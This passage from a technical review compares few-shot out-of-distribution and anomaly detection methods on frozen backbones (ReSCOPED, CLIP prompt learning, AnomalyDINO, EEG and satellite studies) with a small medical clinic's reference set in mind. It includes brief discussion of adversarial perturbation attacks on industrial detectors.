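Barkley and colleagues also tested ReSCOPED, which computes the same ratio as their earlier detector, SCOPED, but on embeddings instead of images. It uses a small diffusion model trained on the ID embeddings. They picked one noise level by testing SVHN against CelebA, then used it for every dataset.

Averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO, ReSCOPED scored 0.614 with the small DINOv3 model, while Mahalanobis scored 0.707. With the base model, ReSCOPED scored higher, 0.834 to 0.797, and with the large model the two were practically tied at 0.882 and 0.887. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as backbones improve.

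That may not hold for small reference sets. ReSCOPED trains for 150,000 steps with 256 embeddings each, or 768 passes over CIFAR-10's training images. The same schedule would make 384,000 passes over the clinic's 100 photographs, and the diffusion model would probably memorise them. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem because it needs no training.

The results on text are more mixed. Barkley and colleagues embedded each input by averaging a frozen language model's internal states over all the input's words. They compared BERT, an older and much smaller model, with three sizes of Qwen3. In CLINC150, the OOD inputs are requests that fit none of an assistant's 150 known categories, while in SST they come from different text collections.

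| Backbone | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

Larger models clearly help on CLINC150. On SST, BERT with the simple score beats all three Qwen3 models, so the two detectors' results converge there only because ReSCOPED catches up with the simple score.

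### The case for fine-tuning

The older view is that near-OOD detection needs a network adapted to the ID data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned all the weights of a Vision Transformer on labelled CIFAR-100 images. The model had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. With the class-based Mahalanobis score, it reached an AUROC of 0.955 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, up from a previous best of about 0.85. The three researchers also tried the task themselves and scored about 0.96.

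Fort and colleagues plotted the embeddings before and after fine-tuning. The pre-trained model already separated the ID classes from each other well, but its Mahalanobis scores clearly separated the OOD images only after fine-tuning.

Barkley and colleagues dispute that this step is still necessary, and the results for the two CIFAR pairs allow a rough comparison:

| Backbone and score | CIFAR-100 as ID | CIFAR-10 as ID |
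|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT-B/16, class-based Mahalanobis | 0.955 | 0.984 |
| Frozen DINOv3 large, ReSCOPED | 0.943 | 0.969 |
| Frozen ViT-B/16, label-free Mahalanobis | – | 0.869 |

They describe the frozen result on CIFAR-100 as closely matching the fine-tuned one. The AUROC gap is small, but with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the frozen detector misorders about twice as many ID-OOD pairs (3.1% against 1.6%), despite its larger and newer backbone.

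The last row can be compared more directly with the first because both use the same architecture. Fine-tuning raises AUROC from 0.869 to 0.984, though some of that gain may come from the class labels used in the score. So Fort and colleagues seem to have been right about the backbones of their time, but better pre-training has since achieved most of the same gain without labels.

Both sides used 50,000 ID images, so neither tells the clinic what to do with 100.

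Fort and colleagues also found that known OOD examples, which the clinic could collect over time, can stand in for more ID samples. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings of ID images plus a few images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. One image per OOD class raised AUROC to 0.987, and ten raised it to 0.995. But the OOD test images came from the same ten classes, so the result shows that a detector can learn to catch particular kinds of OOD input. If the clinic trained its detector on chest X-rays submitted by mistake, the detector would catch more chest X-rays but might be no better at catching an unfamiliar disease.

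### Detection from class names alone

A vision-language model can detect OOD inputs without any ID images. The usual choice is CLIP, whose shared embedding space allows a direct comparison of images and phrases. Maximum concept matching (MCM) compares an image embedding f with the text embedding tᵢ of every ID class name and computes

MCM(x) = maxᵢ [ exp(sim(f, tᵢ)/τ) / ∑ⱼ exp(sim(f, tⱼ)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a temperature. A high MCM(x) means one class name fits much better than the others, so 1 − MCM(x) serves as the OOD score.

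Suppose the ID classes are cats, dogs and horses, and τ = 1. A photograph of a dog might have similarities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20, which give an MCM of 0.356. A photograph of a house might have similarities of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22, which give 0.337. The two scores are close, but AUROC depends only on their order.

With ImageNet's 1,000 class names, MCM reaches an average AUROC of 0.908 on four far-OOD sets. For a user with many nameable classes, that is a strong result without any in-distribution images.

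The clinic can't use MCM as it stands, because with a single class name the fraction is always 1, whatever the image shows. The clinic would have to add names for things it doesn't want, such as "a chest X-ray" or "a photo of the outside of an eye". Fort and colleagues tested this with CLIP, giving it the names of both the ID and the OOD classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, AUROC was 0.948 against CIFAR-10 and 0.996 against SVHN. The clinic could list the usual stray images in advance, but it can't name a disease that nobody has thought of, and CLIP may not recognize the disease on a fundus photograph.

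### Adding a few images without training

Chen, Li and Chen (2024), in *Dual-Adapter*, combine class names with a few stored images per class and train nothing. Their starting point is Tip-Adapter, an earlier method for classification. For class c, it computes

P_c = f·t_c + α ∑ᵢ exp(−β(1 − f·vᵢ))

where the sum runs over the stored images vᵢ of that class. The first term measures the match with the name and the second the match with the images, α sets the balance between them, and β controls how quickly a stored image loses influence with distance.

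Dual-Adapter splits CLIP's 512 embedding coordinates into the 256 that distinguish the classes best and the 256 that distinguish them least. It computes P_c once with each half, using ordinary class names for the useful coordinates and phrases such as "background of" a class for the others. It then applies one softmax over both sets of results together. An ID image should match some class clearly in the useful half, while the probability for an OOD image should be spread over both halves.

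With ImageNet as the ID set, average AUROC was 0.923 with one image per class and 0.936 with 16. With eight images per class, AUROC on each of the four OOD sets was within 0.0001 of the result with one, so the images may have contributed little when there were so few. Most of the one-shot gain over MCM probably comes from richer class descriptions and the added background phrases.

The results are also probably optimistic, because Chen and colleagues searched for the best α, β and τ during inference and chose the background phrase according to the OOD dataset. A real user couldn't do either without knowing what OOD inputs to expect.

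### Learned prompts

Prompt learning keeps CLIP frozen but trains part of the text input. In CoOp, the basic method, 16 trainable vectors replace the words "a photo of a" in front of every class name. Each vector has 512 numbers, so there are only 8,192 parameters to train. Gradient descent adjusts them so that the labelled ID images match their own class names best.

CoOp trains only for classification, and several later methods add an objective for OOD detection. LoCoOp uses the embeddings of small patches of each training image to get OOD examples without needing separate OOD images. If the image's correct class isn't among a patch's K best matches, LoCoOp treats the patch as background, such as the sky behind a bird, and trains the prompt so that the patch matches all classes about equally.

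ID-like trains extra prompts that stand for "none of these classes", using the parts of ID images that match their class least. Local-Prompt also trains such negative prompts. SCT builds on LoCoOp but gives the background part of the training objective more weight on images the model already classifies confidently. Mambo learns a separate prompt for background, so that a poor match with the class names does less harm.

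*Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced Mambo, compares most of these methods on the same CLIP backbone. The ID set is ImageNet, and each result is an average over the same four far-OOD sets. GL-MCM is a zero-shot version of MCM that also uses patches, and CoOp uses the same score in this comparison.

| Method | Images per class | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
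| MCM | 0 | 0.908 | 42.8% |
| GL-MCM | 0 | 0.908 | 35.5% |
| CoOp | 1 / 16 | 0.902 / 0.913 | 37.1% / 31.9% |
| LoCoOp | 1 / 16 | 0.923 / 0.933 | 32.3% / 29.0% |
| SCT | 1 / 16 | 0.915 / 0.928 | 33.6% / 27.8% |
| Local-Prompt | 1 / 16 | 0.927 / 0.944 | 34.1% / 24.9% |
| Mambo | 1 / 16 | 0.922 / 0.937 | 30.4% / 25.3% |

The best method gains 0.019 in AUROC from the first 1,000 images and another 0.017 from the next 15,000. Plain CoOp does slightly worse with 1,000 images than GL-MCM does with none, though the difference is smaller than the variation between CoOp's training runs. (With MM-Log, described earlier, extra shots didn't improve far-OOD detection steadily either.)

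The paper describes Mambo as the best method at every number of shots, but in its table Local-Prompt has better AUROC at both counts shown here and better FPR95 at 16 shots. Dual-Adapter's AUROC of 0.936 at 16 shots would put it level with Mambo and slightly above LoCoOp. MCM's average is identical in the two papers, so comparing results across them is reasonable. Using the images without training is therefore competitive with most prompt learning here, if the method's tuned settings carry over to new data.

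Near-OOD detection looks far worse. On SSB-hard, NINCO and a third near-OOD set, the four prompt-learning methods tested had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52, which is chance level. These figures may be too low. In the same experiment, Mambo averaged 0.797 over three other OOD sets. Two of them, iNaturalist and the textures, also appear in the main comparison, where Mambo scored at least 0.957 and 0.869. If those scores held here, its AUROC on the third set would be at most 0.564, which is hard to believe for a set of varied everyday photographs. The two evaluations probably differed in some way, which may also have lowered the near-OOD results.

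With few classes, near-OOD detection can be easy. The paper also tested a ten-class and a 20-class part of ImageNet against each other. With four ID images per class, all four methods reached about 0.96 when the ten classes were ID (40 images) and about 0.99 when the 20 classes were ID (80 images). The paper gives no zero-shot result for comparison, so the class names may account for most of this performance.

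In *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching*, Chen, Fang and Xue (2026) use the image patches that best match a class to refine its prototype, and the next-best matches as stand-ins for OOD data. They also compare text with images in both directions. They report better AUROC and FPR95 than earlier methods on ImageNet across several shot counts.

### Light training at equal sample counts

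*Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of training with the same number of labelled images. Each starts from a Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and uses no text. Full tuning changes every weight. A linear probe trains only a classifier on top of the frozen network. Adapters are small trainable modules inside an otherwise frozen network, and visual prompts are ten trainable vectors added to the input of each layer.

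Their linear-probe results include a nearest-neighbour score. Because the probe leaves the embeddings unchanged, this score measures how well a frozen backbone detects OOD data at each sample size without training. It appears in the table as "frozen", and the other rows use the trained classifier's energy score. ImageNet and Food-101 are tested against four far-OOD sets, and CIFAR-100 against Tiny-ImageNet, which is a harder case. All figures are AUROCs.

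| ID set | Detector | 2 per class | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Frozen | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.854 |
| ImageNet | Linear probe | 0.876 | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.917 |
| ImageNet | Adapters | 0.854 | 0.895 | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.910 |
| ImageNet | Full tuning | 0.691 | 0.789 | 0.862 | 0.868 | 0.911 |
| Food-101 | Frozen | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
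| Food-101 | Full tuning | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100 | Frozen | 0.713 | 0.742 | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear probe | 0.646 | 0.671 | 0.745 | 0.796 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adapters | 0.725 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.823 | 0.849 |
| CIFAR-100 | Visual prompts | 0.775 | 0.788 | 0.793 | 0.796 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full tuning | 0.616 | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.825 |

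The frozen rows are the best evidence so far on the clinic's question, because they vary the number of references for a training-free score on a general-purpose backbone. For far-OOD data, AUROC barely changes as references are added, and it is already 0.997 with 202 food photographs, two per class. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, though the backbone had seen those classes during pre-training.

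On CIFAR-100, AUROC keeps rising from 200 to 50,000 images. Each doubling adds 0.02 to 0.03 up to 1,600 images and about 0.01 after that. This fits the earlier expectation that a nearest-neighbour curve flattens later for near-OOD inputs.

Light training can replace many samples. With 200 labelled images, visual prompts reach 0.775, and the frozen detector needs between 800 and 1,600 images to match that. Adapters with 400 images do slightly better than the frozen detector with 1,600. The advantage shrinks with more data, and visual prompts fall behind the frozen detector when all 50,000 images are used.

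Full tuning is the worst option in nearly every few-shot case. Dong and colleagues suspect that it destroys general knowledge from pre-training. To test this, they joined each image's original embedding to its fine-tuned one and trained a new classifier on the pair. At two images per class on ImageNet, average AUROC over six scores rose from 0.736 to 0.811. The original embeddings evidently held information that the tuned ones had lost.

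All these training methods learn to tell ID classes apart, so they need at least two classes. If every image is labelled "normal fundus photograph", a classifier can be right every time without learning anything. The clinic could train on another label, such as left or right eye, but the network would then learn what distinguishes the two eyes, which has little to do with disease.

### Learning to compare in advance

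Another approach moves the training to before the new domain is known. Cappio Borlino, Bucci and Tommasi (2022), in *Semantic Novelty Detection via Relational Reasoning*, introduced ReSeND, a network that judges whether two images show the same class. They trained it once on ImageNet:

1. Pair each training image with a random image of the same class (label 1) and with one of a different class (label 0).
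2. Compute an embedding of both images, then pass the two embeddings together through a small transformer that outputs a similarity σ between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the whole network to minimise the squared difference between σ and the label.

ReSeND needs no further training in a new domain. It averages the embeddings of each ID class into a prototype, compares a new image with every prototype, and applies a softmax to the similarities. The highest softmax value measures how normal the image is. With only one class, that value is always 1, as in MCM, so the clinic would have to use the raw similarity instead.

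On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ReSeND's average AUROC was 0.765. The best fine-tuned detector got 0.705, but Cappio Borlino and colleagues tuned it for only about 30 seconds, the time ReSeND needs for its predictions. This is a fair test for a device with very little computing power, but it provides little evidence about how the methods compare when a user can let training finish overnight.

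A later study from the same university, Politecnico di Torino, found that a much simpler method often does better (Lu, D'Ascenzi and colleagues, 2023, *Large Class Separation is not what you need for Relational Reasoning-based OOD Detection*). The study compared detectors that had only been pre-trained on ImageNet and had access to the same ID images. In the first AUROC column, the ID and test images share a visual style. In the second, their styles differ, as when the ID images are photographs and the test images are sketches.

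| Detector | Same style | Different style | Comparisons per image, same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, class prototypes | 0.646 | 0.561 | 25 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.675 | 0.590 | 25 |
| ReSeND | 0.699 | 0.649 | 25 |
| ReSeND with a new training loss | 0.711 | 0.641 | 25 |
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 0.764 | 0.642 | 4,100 |

The new loss stops pushing "same" and "different" pairs apart once a small margin separates them. Lu and colleagues found that weaker separation during pre-training generally transferred better to new classes, up to a point.

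Plain nearest neighbours are clearly better when the style stays the same. They also take less computation than ReSeND, although Lu and colleagues object that they need 4,100 comparisons instead of 25. A distance between two embeddings of 2,048 numbers takes about 2,000 multiplications, so 4,100 distances take about 8 million. Each ReSeND comparison runs a transformer with nearly 29 million parameters on three vectors, so 25 comparisons take roughly 2 billion. Storing the 4,100 embeddings takes about 34 megabytes. For the clinic's 100 photographs, neither the computation nor the storage matters.

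The advantage disappears when the style changes. Individual references then seem to mislead the detector, perhaps because the nearest one resembles the input in style rather than content. This matters if the clinic buys a new camera, although sketches and photographs differ much more than images from two fundus cameras do.

Training a network to compare images can also make very small reference sets usable. In *One Representation to Rule Them All*, Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021) trained a network on hundreds of thousands of small practice tasks. Each task had five known classes, five images per class, and test images, half of which belonged to none of those classes. On new classes from CIFAR-100, the network reached an AUROC of 0.902 with 25 reference images. But the practice tasks used other classes from the same dataset, and Kvinge and colleagues concluded that detection was still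 far from satisfactory on datasets very different from the training data, as the clinic's would be.

### When tuning still wins

Newer backbones have strengthened the case against fine-tuning but haven't settled it. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, argue that common benchmarks are too easy because large pre-trained models solve them almost completely. They built harder tests by splitting the classes of a single dataset into ID and OOD halves, so that a detector can't succeed by recognising which dataset an image comes from. The datasets include textures, aerial photographs, scenes and 196 models of car. Large pre-trained models greatly improved detection without further training, but fine-tuning on the ID data was still best in some situations.

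Requests to a voice assistant may be one such case. With five labelled examples for each of CLINC150's 150 kinds of request, Talur and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.948. The frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 0.903, even though Barkley and colleagues fitted its score on the full training set. The test protocols may differ, but the labels seem to have helped more here than a much larger backbone and many more samples.

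Labels help when ID and OOD inputs differ in ways that pre-training did not emphasise. Two requests about a bank account can be of different kinds yet use nearly the same words, and labelled examples teach the network which differences matter. Similarly, a fundus photograph with an early sign of disease may differ from a normal one by a few small spots. The clinic's 100 normal photographs contain no labels that would teach a network to detect these spots. A backbone pre-trained on many retinal images, with and without disease, might already detect them, and would leave all 100 photographs for the reference set and the threshold.

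## Applied studies: factory inspection, medical data and remote sensing

Much like the clinic, a factory that launches a new product has a few normal examples, hardly any defective ones and little time to train a network. Several detectors with frozen backbones can rank products well using a single normal photograph, but the result depends heavily on how alike the products are.

### Comparing patches instead of whole images

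A scratch that covers 1% of a photograph may barely change the embedding of the whole image. PatchCore, introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), therefore compares small patches. Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *AnomalyDINO*, adapted this idea to DINOv2 and very few images. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Resize each normal image so that its shorter side is 448 pixels, and compute one embedding for every patch of 14 by 14 pixels. A square image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches.
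2. Store these embeddings in a memory bank, along with those from rotated copies of the image.
3. For each patch p of a new image, find the closest stored patch m and record the distance d(p) = minₘ [1 − cos(p, m)].
4. Average the largest 1% of these distances, which means ten patches for a square image. This average is the image's score.

For some products, the detector also masks the background, so that an odd shadow doesn't raise the score.

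Suppose normal patches are at distance 0.1 from the bank, and a scratch affects ten patches, which are at distance 0.5. The average over all 1,024 patches is 0.104, while the average of the ten largest distances is 0.5. Using only the largest distance would also catch the scratch, but a normal image with one odd patch at 0.5 would score just as high. Averaging the ten largest distances gives that image a score of 0.14.

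PatchCore uses the largest distance. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), it extracts 784 patch embeddings per image with a frozen WideResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, and averages each patch's distance to its nine nearest stored patches. A typical product with 200 to 300 normal images yields about 200,000 embeddings, which PatchCore thins out with K-Center, the selection method that did badly for UFCOD on SVHN. A set of only a few images needs little thinning.

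### Results with 1 to 16 normal images

The table gives image-level AUROC, averaged over the 15 categories of MVTec or the 12 of VisA. The last detector in each group, from *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* (Zhu, 2026), adds two corrections to AnomalyDINO.

| Benchmark | Detector | 1 image | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec | PatchCore | 0.834 | 0.863 | 0.888 | – | – |
| MVTec | AnomalyDINO (672 pixels) | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.984 |
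| MVTec | Zhu | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| VisA | PatchCore | 0.799 | 0.816 | 0.853 | – | – |
| VisA | AnomalyDINO (672 pixels) | 0.874 | 0.897 | 0.926 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| VisA | Zhu | 0.930 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

One image is enough for a high AUROC, but more images still remove many errors. Using 16 images instead of one reduces the share of pairs that Zhu's detector orders wrongly from 3.6% to 1.1% on MVTec and from 7.0% to 3.9% on VisA. Damm and colleagues cite a detector that uses the full training sets and reaches AUROCs of 0.998 on MVTec (0.2% of pairs ordered wrongly) and 0.989 on VisA (1.1%).

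With a single reference image, the result also depends on which image the factory picks. AnomalyDINO's average score across the 12 products in VisA had a standard deviation of 0.012 over three runs with different reference images. With 16 images, this fell to 0.002. Averaging across products reduces the variation, so the one-image standard deviation for a single product would be about 0.04 if the products vary independently.

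### The best training-free detectors

Several papers from 2026 improve on AnomalyDINO without training. *SubspaceAD* (2026) replaces the memory bank with a summary of the directions in which normal patches vary. If μ is the mean patch embedding and the columns of C are those directions, the score of a patch z is the squared length of whatever they can't explain:

s(z) = ‖(I − CCᵀ)(z − μ)‖²

*Unlocking Dense Vision Foundation Models for Training-Free Few-Shot Anomaly Detection* (Liu and Xu, 2026) presents DPLM-AD, which fits 12 such summaries to different groups of patches. *DuoAD* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the memory bank but gives more weight to patches that the backbone treats as important.

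| Detector | Backbone | MVTec, 1 / 4 images | VisA, 1 / 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SubspaceAD* | DINOv2, giant | 0.971 / 0.979 | 0.934 / 0.947 |
| DPLM-AD | DINOv3, large | 0.968 / 0.981 | 0.937 / 0.944 |
| DuoAD | DINOv3 | 0.975 / 0.985 | 0.933 / 0.955 |
| Zhu | DINOv2, base | 0.964 / 0.983 | 0.930 / 0.949 |

These differences are too small to show which method is best, since changing the reference image shifts DPLM-AD's average on MVTec with one image by about 0.010. Tang and colleagues also report a version that reaches 0.977 on MVTec with one image, but it uses unlabelled images from the target domain to decide which rotated or flipped copies to store. A factory would have to collect those extra images but wouldn't have to check them.

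Better statistics help less as images are added. One of Zhu's corrections removes what a patch has in common with its surroundings, which helps reveal a part that looks normal but sits at the wrong angle, such as a bent pin. The other halves the variation in the 64 directions in which normal patches vary most. On VisA, the two together added 0.020 with one image but only 0.004 with 16. In the experiments on text, the gain from shrinkage also fell as samples were added.

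Liu and Xu's comparison is cleaner because they ran both SubspaceAD and DPLM-AD on the same DINOv3 embeddings. On average across all 27 categories, DPLM-AD with one image (0.954) matched SubspaceAD with four (0.953).

Fitting 12 summaries instead of one at first lowered AUROC from 0.940 to 0.911. DINOv3's patch embeddings partly encode where in the image a patch lies, and 32 directions in their 1,024-dimensional space accounted for 81% of the variance in normal images. The 12 groups therefore tended to reflect location instead of appearance, so a normal part that had shifted could look abnormal. After Liu and Xu removed those 32 directions, using 12 summaries raised AUROC from 0.941 to 0.949. They estimated the directions from 12 artificial images of plain greys and smooth gradients, so the correction requires no ID samples. It might also help the clinic, since the optic disc (where the nerve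 leaves the eye) is on opposite sides in left and right eyes.

### Why one image can be enough

One photograph gives 1,024 reference vectors, and rotated copies give more. If the products are nearly identical, almost every patch of a new normal item closely matches one of these vectors. The references then only have to cover the variety of surfaces within one item, plus small differences in position and lighting.

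The number of vectors can't be the whole explanation, because PatchCore gets 784 from one image and its AUROC on MVTec is still only 0.834. Most of AnomalyDINO's advantage seems to come from its backbone. When Damm and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet, AnomalyDINO was only slightly better than PatchCore. Masking and rotation added about 0.02 to the AUROC.

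Results also depend on how similar the products look in the images. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) ran an AnomalyDINO-style detector on MVTec and on MPDD, a set of metal parts photographed at varying angles and against varying backgrounds. With one image, AUROC was 0.965 on MVTec but 0.748 on MPDD. Eight images raised the MPDD result only to 0.819. On Real-IAD, a larger benchmark that is also harder and covers 30 kinds of product, DuoAD with a DINOv2 backbone reached 0.851 with one image and 0.887 with four.

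Medical images vary more than factory products do. On brain scans, HiMatch-AD worked much better when it could choose its four references from a large pool, so one fundus photograph is unlikely to be enough for the clinic. At 448 by 448 pixels each, the clinic's 100 photographs would provide 102,400 patches, and comparing patches may find small lesions better than comparing whole images.

Those 102,400 patches don't help set the alarm threshold, because the alarm applies to whole images. A hundred photographs give 100 calibration scores, however many patches each contains. A factory with one normal photograph has no calibration scores, because it has no second image to score against the first. It can still rank new products by how suspicious they look, but it has no data to set a false-alarm rate.

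Zhu notes that patch detectors also struggle when a part is missing or the number of parts is wrong, because every remaining patch can look normal. Adding more reference images won't solve this problem.

### When a reference image contains a defect

A nearest-neighbour detector accepts any patch that resembles one in its memory bank, so a stored defect makes it accept similar defects. *When More References Hurt* measured this effect on photographs of steel strips. It started with a memory bank of 51,200 patches from eight clean images and replaced some of them with defective patches. It scored the detector by AUPRC, roughly the share of flagged patches that are defective, averaged over thresholds.

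| Defective share of the bank | Number of patches | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.103 |
| 0.5% | 256 | 0.076 |
| 1% | 512 | 0.071 |
| 5% | 2,560 | 0.063 |
| 20% | 10,240 | 0.059 |

The first 256 defective patches do more harm than the next 10,000, which makes sense because more examples of a defect change little once the bank contains one.

One overlooked defective image could easily introduce that many. In the same study, unchecked images contained about 600 defective patches each, which is 1.2% of a bank this size. But patches from one image would mostly show one kind of defect, so they would mainly hide defects of that kind, whereas the experiment probably mixed several kinds.

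The study then tested a remedy for cases where a factory has two clean images and eight unchecked ones. The detector measures how far each unchecked patch is from the clean patches and discards the farthest 20%. This removed 78% of the defective patches, along with 14% of the normal ones. The table compares AUPRC on the data used to develop the method and on held-out data.

| Reference images | Development data | Held-out data |
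|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| 8 clean | 0.103 | 0.141 |
| 2 clean and 8 unchecked | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| The same, farthest 20% removed | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| The same, all defective patches removed | 0.107 | 0.100 |

(On held-out data, the last two rows average five runs and the others six.)

Discarding the farthest patches worked better than using all of them in all five held-out runs that allow a comparison. But contamination doesn't seem to be the main problem, because adding the eight extra images to the two clean ones barely helped even with every defective patch removed (last row), while adding six more clean images raised AUPRC from 0.098 to 0.141. Perhaps the normal areas of a defective strip differ from ordinary steel, or the eight images happened to resemble the test images less.

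The two columns also show that a single sample-size curve can be misleading. Performance seemed to level off at two clean images on the development data, but eight images worked much better than two on the held-out data.

Images of defective items can supply normal samples if someone marks the defect. *What Remains Normal?* (2026) added the unmarked patches of these images to the candidates for the reference set. On MVTec, pixel-level average precision, a measure much like AUPRC, rose from 73.3% to 77.0% with the same number of stored patches. Storing 5.3% more patches added only 0.01 points, so the gain came from the kind of patch rather than the number, probably because clean images contain nothing like the normal surface right next to a defect.

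A factory might manage without any verified images. Damm and colleagues tested a version of AnomalyDINO that compares the images in a test batch with one another, which can work because nearly all patches are normal even when some items are defective. AUROC was 0.942 on MVTec, below the result with one verified image, and 0.907 on VisA, slightly better than with two verified images. The factory would not have to check the images first, but it would still have to collect many of them for the batch.

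### Deliberate attacks

Khan and Krawczyk studied what happens when an attacker who knows the backbone and the scoring rule alters the images. The attacker can change the brightness of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is hard to see, and tries to make normal items look defective and defective items look normal.

| Benchmark (4 reference images) | No attack | Attack | Attack with defence |
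|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec | 0.975 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 | 0.618 |
| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 | 0.594 |

The attack mostly reverses the ranking, and extra reference images hardly help. AUROC on MVTec under attack was 0.208 with one reference image and 0.235 with eight. The attack moves the new image's embeddings rather than exploiting the references, and a frozen backbone has no protection against that.

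The defence scores several slightly shifted copies of each image, takes the median for each patch, and adds a small network that tries to restore altered embeddings. That network learns from the reference images, so more images do help here. With the defence, AUROC on MVTec was 0.651 with one image and 0.826 with eight. The defence does not lower AUROC on unaltered MVTec images, but lowers it by about 0.02 on VisA and MPDD.

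Khan and Krawczyk also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker reduced the MVTec result with four images to 0.671, so the defence is only a partial remedy. The attacks change the digital image, so the attacker needs access to it between the camera and the detector. Khan and Krawczyk leave changes to the physical object for future work.

### EEG recordings and a score below chance

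In medicine, an unexpected input is often a familiar signal recorded or processed differently. Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested the detection of such inputs in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, using electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The recordings came from two hospital datasets, TUAB with more than 2,300 participants and CAUEEG with 1,122, and were cut into two-second segments. To create OOD data, they altered the test recordings, for example by filtering out slow brain waves or measuring voltages against a different electrode.

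The table gives AUROC on TUAB and then on CAUEEG. The Mahalanobis score uses embeddings from a network trained to diagnose patients. SITN uses a generative model trained on the same EEG data to map each segment back to noise, then checks whether the result looks like the random noise the model was trained with.

| Change to the recordings | Mahalanobis | SITN |
|---|---|---|
| Remove activity below 2 Hz | 0.348 / 0.263 | 0.604 / 0.606 |
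| Remove activity below 4 Hz | 0.321 / 0.252 | 0.749 / 0.756 |
| Remove activity below 8 Hz | 0.285 / 0.153 | 0.872 / 0.899 |
| Remove activity above 15 Hz | 0.541 / 0.519 | 0.990 / 0.994 |
| Use a different reference electrode | 0.851 / 0.925 | 0.998 / 0.997 |

When Bomatter and Gouk removed slow activity, the altered recordings looked more normal than the originals by Mahalanobis score, and detection got worse as they removed more. This is probably because filtering removes some of the variation between recordings, so their embeddings move towards a class mean. The OOD point at (0, 0) in the first section's toy example got the lowest possible Mahalanobis score for the same reason. Reversing the sign of the score wouldn't solve the problem, because it would turn the 0.925 for a changed electrode into 0.075.

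The same failure could happen with a frozen backbone, for instance if a blurred fundus photograph produced an embedding close to the average. The clinic can test for this without real OOD images by blurring, darkening and cropping some of its own photographs and checking whether their scores rise.

The exact figures don't apply to a frozen model, because Bomatter and Gouk trained both networks on the EEG data. They also varied the amount of training data, starting with five segments from each of 25 participants. Adding segments from new participants improved detection more than adding the same number from existing participants. This experiment varied the training data rather than the stored references, but the result is consistent with the earlier point that repeated samples from one patient add less than samples from new patients.

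The study also shows that detection can restore a diagnostic system's accuracy. On TUAB, the network was 80.5% accurate on unaltered recordings and 67.5% accurate when half of the recordings had the wrong sampling rate, so it must have been right on only about 55% of the altered ones, where guessing gives 50%. Rejecting suspicious segments with SITN brought accuracy back to 80.7%. Bomatter and Gouk set the threshold for 1% false alarms, and it rejected 1.5% of the unaltered segments, which came from people who weren't in the calibration data.

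### Satellite and aerial images

Satellite and aerial images vary with the region, the sensor and the season, so even an image of an ordinary scene can differ from the training data. In *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić (2023) used 27 kinds of urban scene as ID data, with 500 training images of each, or 13,500 in total. They scored a new image by its average cosine distance to the five nearest training images.

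| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Food photographs as OOD | 0.997 |
| Everyday objects as OOD | 0.990 |
| Rural scenes from the same dataset as OOD | 0.958 |
| Urban scenes as ID and other scenes as OOD, both from a second dataset | 0.867 |

The normal images in the last row show familiar kinds of scene but come from another collection with a different range of resolutions. The share of wrongly ordered pairs is three times as high as for rural scenes from the original dataset. This row is the most relevant to the clinic because a new fundus camera could have a similar effect.

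Dimitrić and colleagues fine-tuned their network on all 13,500 images and never varied the number, so we can learn little from their study about how many reference images a frozen backbone needs. Performance also depended on how they trained the network, since lowering the learning rate whenever progress stalled raised AUROC on rural scenes from 0.901 to 0.964 with the same images. A user with a frozen backbone can't improve it this way, although Bergman and colleagues' frozen network also worked well on aerial photographs.
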